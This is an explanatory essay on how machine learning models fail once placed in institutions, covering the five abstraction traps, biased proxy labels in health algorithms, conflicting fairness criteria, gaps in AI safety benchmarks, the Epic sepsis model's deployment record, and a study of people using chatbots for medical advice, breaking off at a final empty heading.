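Machine learning engineers leave out context on purpose, whereas the designers of the French lighting kit overlooked the size of people's rooms by accident. Engineers reduce a problem to its inputs, its outputs and a measure of success, which lets them use much the same method to predict loan defaults and hospital bills. Computer scientists call this abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) agree that machine learning depends on it, but they criticize research on fair machine learning for usually treating fairness as a property of a model's outputs. They argue that this can lead engineers into any of five abstraction traps.

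### The five traps

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" draws most of its examples from risk scores that help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. An engineer might check only that such a score treats two groups alike, which leaves out the judge, who makes the decision. This is the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. Suppose a tool recommends release for 70% of each group, but judges overrule 10% of those recommendations in one group and 30% in the other. They then release 63% of the first group and 49% of the second.

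Engineers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a method in a setting it doesn't suit. Programmers prize reusable code, and some researchers have published fairness corrections that can be added to any classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories). These corrections ignore how much the harm from an error varies between settings. An employer wastes an hour on an interview if a hiring tool wrongly picks a weak candidate, but if a court's tool makes the same kind of error and marks a harmless defendant as dangerous, that person may stay locked up until trial. A correction that tolerates such errors in hiring could therefore do serious damage in court. Selbst and colleagues add that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool.

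In the formalism trap, a formula replaces a concept that it only partly captures. American employment regulators have a guideline that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate, and researchers turned this ratio into a mathematical measure of bias. In law, the ratio is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test is relevant to the job, and the rejected applicants can reply that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well. The formula leaves out this exchange. An employer with a ratio of 85% may conclude that it has nothing more to examine, even if some applicants have good grounds to complain.

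A new tool also changes the setting where people use it, and engineers who ignore this fall into the ripple effect trap. They test a risk score as if the court will work as before. But some judges may defer to the score while others resent it. Defendants may lie on the questionnaire used to calculate it. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, asked how many of their friends had been arrested. Selbst and colleagues also worry that a score for dangerousness will lead judges to neglect other aims of sentencing, such as rehabilitation, because those aims have no score.

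Solutionism is the assumption that the answer must be a piece of technology. An engineer who starts with a risk score can keep improving it without asking whether the court needs one. A government that wants fewer people in jail before trial could simply release most people charged with non-violent offences. Missing a court date may also be partly a sign of poverty, and predicting better who will miss one does nothing to help them attend. Selbst and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider solutionism first and work backwards through the other traps. They also want researchers to compare any proposal with what people already do, because without the tool the decision is left to judges, who have biases of their own.

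Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and did not measure how often each trap leads to harm. Some of the harms they describe, such as the narrowing of sentencing, are hypothetical. For one kind of framing error, though, there is strong evidence from a widely used system.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and rely on commercial algorithms to find those patients. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had its scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked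 doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, without using race. Cost was a proxy label, a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the thing people care about. Cost seemed a sensible choice because sick people generally cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons such as trouble getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination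 by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were. Checking the predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same.

To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

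| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, quote better-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. Those figures come from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, so they do not show the effect of changing what the algorithm predicts.

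Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health instead of at random would have raised the share to 26.9%.

This is good evidence for the framing trap, but it also counts against a sweeping version of the argument. People introduced the fault before training, and the team needed medical records to find it, but the remedy was technical. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer developed a label that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%. This improvement did not require hospital reform, but it also did not address why Black patients had received less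 care.

### Two standards that cannot both hold

Even with a better label, people can still disagree about what it means to treat two groups fairly. The company behind COMPAS relied on calibration, which requires that, among people who get a score of 60%, about 60% in each group go on to reoffend. ProPublica relied on equal error rates, which require that the score wrongly mark as high-risk the same share of people who do not reoffend in each group, and miss the same share of those who do.

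A hypothetical court assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants each. It marks each defendant as high-risk, meaning a 60% chance of a new arrest, or low-risk, meaning a 20% chance. The base rate, the proportion of a group arrested again, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a new arrest | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| High-risk defendants with a new arrest | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
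| Low-risk defendants with a new arrest | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Marked high-risk, among those with no new arrest | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Marked low-risk, among those with a new arrest | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The score meets the first standard exactly, but someone who would not be arrested again is about four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B. The court could instead set both error rates at 20% in each group. It would then label 500 people in group A as high-risk, 400 of them correctly, and 380 in group B, 240 of them correctly. "High-risk" would mean an 80% chance of a new arrest in group A and a 63% chance in group B, so judges would have a reason to treat people with the same label differently.

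A little algebra shows why no adjustment can fix this. Let p be a group's base rate, f the share of harmless people whom the score marks high-risk, and m the share of reoffenders whom it marks low-risk. The odds of a new arrest are then:

- for high-risk defendants, p/(1 − p) × (1 − m)/f
- for low-risk defendants, p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − f)

If two groups have the same f and m but different values of p, the odds differ and the labels mean different things for each group, unless f and m are both zero and the score never makes a mistake.

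Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores with any number of levels, using average scores in place of error rates. A score can meet all the standards only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even nearly meeting them all requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies however people arrive at the scores, so a panel of human experts would face the same conflict.

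Kleinberg and colleagues offer the theorem as a way to think about trade-offs and don't recommend either standard. A court that knows the theorem can stop asking suppliers for a score that meets both. Selbst and colleagues connect the theorem with the formalism trap. They argue that the choice between the definitions cannot be made mathematically, so it has to depend on what each kind of error does to people in the particular setting. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, find the result unsurprising, because outside mathematics people can hold incompatible ideas of fairness in different contexts.

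These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the theorem shows that a formula can't settle the question. The critics' better objection is that the theorem takes the base rates as given. The base rates in the table are arrest rates, and if police patrol group A's streets more heavily, they will arrest more of its members for the same conduct. Cooper and Abrams make a similar point about accuracy, which researchers often measure against past records. If lenders once marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that copies those records will count as accurate. A court that starts by choosing between error rates may never check whether its labels are wrong.

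### Do safety tests have the same problem?

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the five traps to AI safety, fair machine learning, and research on robots and vehicles that interact with people. They trace AI safety to a fear of extinction, fair machine learning to concern about inequality, and the robotics research to the risk of accidents. They credit AI safety with widening the usual frame by asking whether a system's programmed objective matches what people want. But they say its formal work often assumes perfectly rational agents and treats effects on society as more quantities to model. For example, engineers may include a self-driving car's effect on traffic in their calculations without asking whether such cars should become the main form of transport.

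That description fits the more theoretical research of the time better than the capability testing that developers now use to decide on releases. For current practice, evidence about what the tests leave out is more relevant. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, recording which risks each one covers, how those risks are quantified, and how the results are connected to the world outside the test.

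They found that 170 of the benchmarks, or 81%, tested only for known risks using triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Another 33 searched for new forms of expected risks, and only two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. Just 72 stated which risks they did not cover.

The scoring was also crude. Pass or fail rates were the main or only measure in 166 benchmarks (79%), so a mildly offensive reply and a dangerous one could count the same. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model answered only a single message. Yu and colleagues describe a chain of proxies much like the one in the health programme, in which a set of prompts represents safety and a number represents the model's replies. Nobody has established that harm falls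 in proportion to that number.

Their ten recommendations follow from these gaps. Designers should document what a benchmark leaves out, search more openly for new failures, and treat familiar technical problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety concerns. They should justify their severity scales, report uncertainty with a margin for safety, and record the exact versions and settings they used. They should also define the harm they are measuring and explain whose values the definition reflects, draw on real conversations, and revise the test with the people it concerns. Finally, they should combine failure rates with estimates of how often the danger arises in use. Two chatbots that each give a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests get the same benchmark score. But if one receives 100 such requests in a million conversations and the other receives 1,000, the first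 gives two harmful answers and the second gives 20.

The counts describe how people design benchmarks but don't measure how much harm the benchmarks fail to prevent. A simple test for a known risk is sometimes appropriate, as with the benefits chatbot's savings limit. Still, the review shows that a good score is weak evidence of safety in use, particularly where harm builds up over a long conversation or depends on who is asking.

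### Putting the context back into the mathematics

Engineers can reply that all engineering leaves things out, and the critics largely agree. Andrus and colleagues say that technical work will always rely on abstraction. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) point out that institutions need abstraction too, since each worker passes on only what the next one needs. They use "misabstraction" to mean a simplified description that omits something critical and causes trouble when people act on it.

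One example is a Dutch public employment agency that invited bids for a system to match jobseekers with work. The tender documents covered privacy and security carefully, but they set no minimum standard for the quality of the matches, gave jobseekers no way to complain, and did not mention discrimination law. The agency may have had a separate complaints procedure. The omissions had not harmed anyone, because nobody had built the system yet, and they were still easy to correct.

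A more ambitious reply is that mathematics can represent some of the missing context, as in performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. In performative prediction, the population depends on the model, so the designer has to judge the model by its error on the people and outcomes that result from its use. Data from before the model was introduced may be misleading.

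Suppose 30% of defendants miss their court dates, and a court starts sending reminders in proportion to the rate p that a model predicts, which changes the actual rate to 30% − p/2. When the model predicts 30%, the court sends enough reminders that only 15% miss court. Engineers retrain the model on the new data and it predicts 15%, so the court sends fewer reminders and the rate rises to 22.5%. After several more rounds, the prediction and the actual rate settle at 20%. If the reminders worked twice as well, so that the rate was 30% − p, retraining would make the prediction alternate between 30% and zero forever. An ordinary accuracy test on the original data would reveal neither pattern.

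Strategic classification deals with people who change their behaviour or answers to get a better result. The designer estimates how much they can change and how difficult that would be, then adjusts the rule to compensate. If a programme requires 60 points and most applicants can easily add 10 by learning which answers score well, the designer might raise the requirement to 70. An honest applicant with 65 points, who would have qualified before, would then fail.

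These methods address much of the objection about ripple effects and some of the objection about framing, because a model can include a judge's response to a score. Selbst and colleagues would probably welcome this, since they advise engineers to include at least one social element in what they model. But somebody has to find out how judges and defendants respond, usually by watching the tool in use or running a pilot study. The findings may not hold in another court, so the portability problem remains.

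The goal also can't be derived from the mathematics. In the example, more people miss court after the accurate prediction of 20% than after the mistaken prediction of 30%, and the court has to decide whether it wants accurate predictions or high attendance. If reminders are cheap, it could send the full number to everyone and do without the model, but only if somebody thinks to consider that option.

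## How a model that passed its tests fails in an institution

The most complete evidence of how a predictive model performs in use comes from hospitals, because hundreds of them have installed the same model and researchers at several have published results. The model predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. About a third of people who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it.

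Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for patient records, built the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Researchers often judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

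Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled outside studies from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65. AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Nine of the sites were hospitals in one network, so the pooled figure is a rough guide to the rest of the country.

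*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 stays at another site, the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

A sepsis model that passed its developer's tests may get different inputs in a hospital, or sepsis may be rarer there. Each hospital also sets its own alert threshold and has a limited number of staff to answer alerts, and a patient's treatment depends on what those staff do.

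### What the model had learned to detect

Epic's calculations were correct. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains why its sepsis model still performed worse than the company had claimed. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

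Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they used only scores from before clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment. Some decline is expected, since hospitals know less about a patient early in a stay. But an early warning is most useful before anyone has acted, and at that stage version 1 added no useful information.

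Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022, with changes meant to address these criticisms. Hospitals can also tune it on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found.

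The new version still depends on how each hospital works. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless the laboratory has returned a blood count, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. That removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 30.1% at Michigan. The researchers measured performance at thresholds that caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the share of all sepsis cases caught at Michigan falls to about 42% (60% of 69.9%). Faster blood tests might let the unchanged model score some of the excluded patients reliably.

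The number of sepsis cases depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of a sepsis prediction model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing anyone the scores. Under three standard definitions, sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of visits, and the model's AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Perhaps none of these definitions matches the moment when a doctor would want a warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before sepsis began under the most common research definition.

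### Why most alerts are false

A nurse who gets an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who really have or develop the condition. It depends on three numbers:

- sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flags
- specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves unflagged
- prevalence, the share of all patients who develop sepsis, also called the base rate

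PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. For version 2 at Michigan, the sensitivity was 0.60, the specificity 0.83 and the prevalence 4.1%. True alerts therefore made up 0.60 × 0.041 = 0.0246 of all patients, and false alerts made up 0.17 × 0.959 = 0.1630. The PPV was 0.0246 / 0.1876, or 13%.

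Of every 1,000 patients, about 41 develop sepsis. The model flags 25 of them, along with 163 of the 959 who don't develop it. Staff therefore have to check 188 patients to find 25 cases, and the other 16 cases never trigger an alert.

The four health systems in the 2026 study compare as follows:

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
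| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but an alert there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. If MetroHealth had Oregon's prevalence and kept its own sensitivity and specificity, about half of its alerts would be right.

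The base rate also explains much of the disagreement over version 1. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), a study of five Colorado hospitals with a co-author from Epic, reported a PPV of 44%, compared with 12% at Michigan. But 18% of the Colorado stays had a billing code for sepsis, while 7% of the Michigan stays met the Michigan study's definition of sepsis. Combining Colorado's sensitivity and specificity with Michigan's prevalence gives a PPV of about 20%, so by this estimate the base rate accounts for 24 of the 32 percentage points between the two results. The Colorado figures also somewhat overstate the model's usefulness, because it typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had first tested the patient's lactate, a common test when they suspect sepsis.

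Sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 visits to nine networked hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill. In a hospital with a lot of sepsis, a larger share of alerts would be correct if the model's accuracy stayed the same, but lower accuracy there may reduce that gain.

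### Where to set the threshold

The hospital deploying the model sets the threshold. For version 1, Epic recommended a score between 5 and 8, and Michigan's operations committee chose 6. For version 2, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would miss more sepsis than it expected if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would get many more alerts if they used Michigan's.

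Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases, and version 1 was already missing two thirds of them at a score of 6. Epic was right that different staff need different settings, since a team whose only job is to look for sepsis can tolerate more false alerts than a nurse with a ward to run. A developer can report results for every possible threshold, but it can't tell a hospital how many extra checks one more detected case is worth.

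### More alerts than staff can answer

The model recalculates its score throughout a patient's stay, so one patient can trigger more than one alert. If each patient triggered only one, a PPV of 13% per patient would mean checking eight people to find one case. Wong and colleagues looked at individual scores and found that staff would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

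*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both ways of counting to 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. These hospitals ran version 2 without tuning it, and staff did not see the scores. The AUC fell from 0.86 with one result per stay to 0.62 with every prediction counted separately, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24.

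The usual evaluation method counts each hospital stay once, using the model's highest score. At Tufts, that meant the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, in the whole stay. This leaves out false alerts from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alert.

Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for several hours, which reduces interruptions. When the Tufts researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think mutes that followed early false alerts silenced later alerts that would have come just before sepsis developed.

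The workload from alerts can change suddenly even if the software does not. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. But the remaining patients were sicker, and total alerts rose by 43%. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, but the extra work would have been a problem even if every alert had been correct.

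In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) included staffing in their simulation of a sepsis programme at NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system where one physician assistant covers about 200 patients per shift. Based on a clinician's estimates, they assumed a patient has a 10% chance of being put forward for a check without an alert and a 60% chance with one. When the assistant has too little time for every request, the simulation picks at random which patients get a check.

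Suppose the assistant can check 20 of 200 patients. If the model flags 40 patients, those 40 lead to 24 requests for a check, and the other 160 lead to 16. The assistant can meet only half of these 40 requests, so a flagged patient has a 30% chance of being checked. If the model flags only the 10 patients with the highest scores, there are 25 requests in total, and each flagged patient has a 48% chance. But those 10 will include fewer of the people with sepsis, so the best threshold depends on how many checks the assistant can make. In the simulation, fixed thresholds missed up to 40% of the sepsis cases that the best threshold would have caught in time.

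The model with the better test score was not always the better choice. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.826, and a model that the researchers trained themselves had 0.806. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model found 13% more cases on average. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a busy assistant reaches only the patients near the top of the list, and the researchers' model ranked those patients better. The results show that a hospital can't choose between two models on AUC alone, although they are simulated and depend on the estimated response rates.

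### What an alert changes

An alert helps only if it leads someone to act differently or sooner. In the 2021 Michigan study, the model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so at most one alerted stay in 38 offered a chance to correct a delay. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied version 1 of the model in two Houston emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). In half of the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

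Staff could benefit more from version 2. In the four health systems, it typically flagged sepsis cases between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, and its AUC was slightly lower when the researchers counted only scores from before that point. The potential benefit was less clear at Mass General Brigham, where counting only scores from before the first lactate test reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

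There is also evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used one. This is an association, and hospitals that introduce alerts may also improve their sepsis care in other ways. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using version 1 with different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. If so, this supports a sociotechnical reading, because the same model would be helping patients in some hospitals and doing little in others.

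*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians by Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), argues that many more medical AI tools fail because of bad implementation than because of weak models. It gives no count to support this. Version 1 is a poor example because the model itself was weak. An eye-screening model from Google is a better example.

### A screening model in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best before a patient notices anything wrong. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. Google's model had matched specialists on stored photographs and could give a result in minutes. Beede and colleagues observed the model in use and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection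 of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020).

The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room for taking photographs. Nurses could see that some of the rejected pictures showed a healthy eye, but under the study's rules those patients still had to be referred to a specialist. For some, that meant a long journey and a day without pay, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The clinics also had to upload each image, and when one lost its internet connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

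Rejecting a blurred image is a sensible precaution, because a patient wrongly given the all-clear could lose their sight. An accuracy score for accepted images reflects the benefit of this caution, but not the journeys patients have to make when their images are rejected. The team later changed the rules so that specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone had to travel, which removed much of the burden without retraining the model.

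### A fairness correction in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department built a model called Smart Check to select benefit applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city tried to make the model fair. Officials left out nationality and gender, consulted outside experts and tested for bias before using it. The first test showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than other applicants. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training, and the gap largely closed.

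The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

The developers had balanced the errors on records of past investigations, and the people in those records may have differed from current applicants. Some of the new gap may also have been chance, because a pilot produces few errors to compare. Either way, passing a fairness test on old cases did not guarantee fairness on new ones. The pilot revealed the problem before the city relied on the model.

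### What a better offline test would have caught

An offline test uses stored records, or runs a model silently so that nobody acts on its output. Such tests could have found many of version 1's faults. Kamran and colleagues used existing records to show that the model depended on doctors' suspicions. A hospital that knew its own sepsis rate could have estimated the PPV before buying the model, and a few weeks of silent running would have shown how many alerts each threshold produced. In Thailand, testing the model on photographs taken in the clinics' own rooms would probably have revealed the rejection rate.

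Repairing the model also helped. Version 2 beat version 1 at every threshold in all four health systems. At 60% sensitivity, PPV ranged from 7% to 14% for version 1 and from 13% to 26% for version 2. To find one case, staff would have had to check between 7 and 14 flagged patients with version 1 and between 4 and 8 with version 2. All four health systems had already used version 1 for alerts and kept the same workflow, so the improvement in accuracy came from the new model and its local tuning. It was therefore wrong to take the 2021 results as proof that better models would not help.

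Other failures would be much harder to find offline. A simulation can include the number of staff, as NewYork-Presbyterian's did, but it needs an estimate of how often they respond to alerts. Stored photographs would not have shown nurses steering patients away from the screening programme. Amsterdam might have learned more from a silent run on current applications, but it would still have had to investigate some of them to find out which flags were wrong.

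Alerts can affect the live data used to evaluate them. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt those orders and so help its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that the effect was small. A silent run avoids this problem, but it can't show whether patients get treatment sooner. The 2026 study didn't measure that either, or whether fewer patients died.

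## How users change what a model achieves

To find out whether a model helps its users, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare how well they do. They call the difference uplift, meaning how much better people perform with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. This kind of experiment is one form of human interaction evaluation, which tests what happens when real people use an AI system for a task.

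Uplift can be small even if the model is very good. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly by itself, people using it answer 50%, and people with a search engine answer 45%. The uplift is five percentage points, and the model's users score 40 points lower than the model does alone. If the people with the search engine had scored 55%, the uplift would be negative.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

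In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

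The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the NHS's. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
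|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The score fell by 29 percentage points when GPT-4o had to rely on a person's description of the symptoms, and by at least another 31 between the conversation and the user's final answer.

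The first loss happened partly because people left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others, whose scenario was a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

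The second loss happened because users could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 39% of these were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The control group chose the right response about as often as the people with chatbots, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The uplift from chatbots was therefore about zero for the decision and negative for the diagnosis. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This explanation places the difficulty with users, but a chatbot could also ask how the headache started, as a doctor would have.

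### Why the usual tests did not predict this

Bean and colleagues checked whether a test that was easier to run would have revealed the same problem. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the 60% needed to pass. For several combinations of model and scenario, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. A model's exam score for a condition was also a poor predictor of how well users would do on it. An exam question already contains the relevant facts, as did the written cases in the benefits office's benchmark, so it does not test whether a model can get those facts from a user.

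Developers often use a second model to play the user, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and claim no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right response 57% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. Their choices were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. If simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another, real people did only two or three points better at choosing a response and no better at naming conditions.

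A model playing a patient has read the whole scenario and is good at summarising it. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), several studies have found that models playing users write predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages. Some developers now use simulators trained on real users' messages instead. This helps, but in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real conversations still scored 28% higher for naturalness than the best simulator's.

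### Newer models and real symptoms

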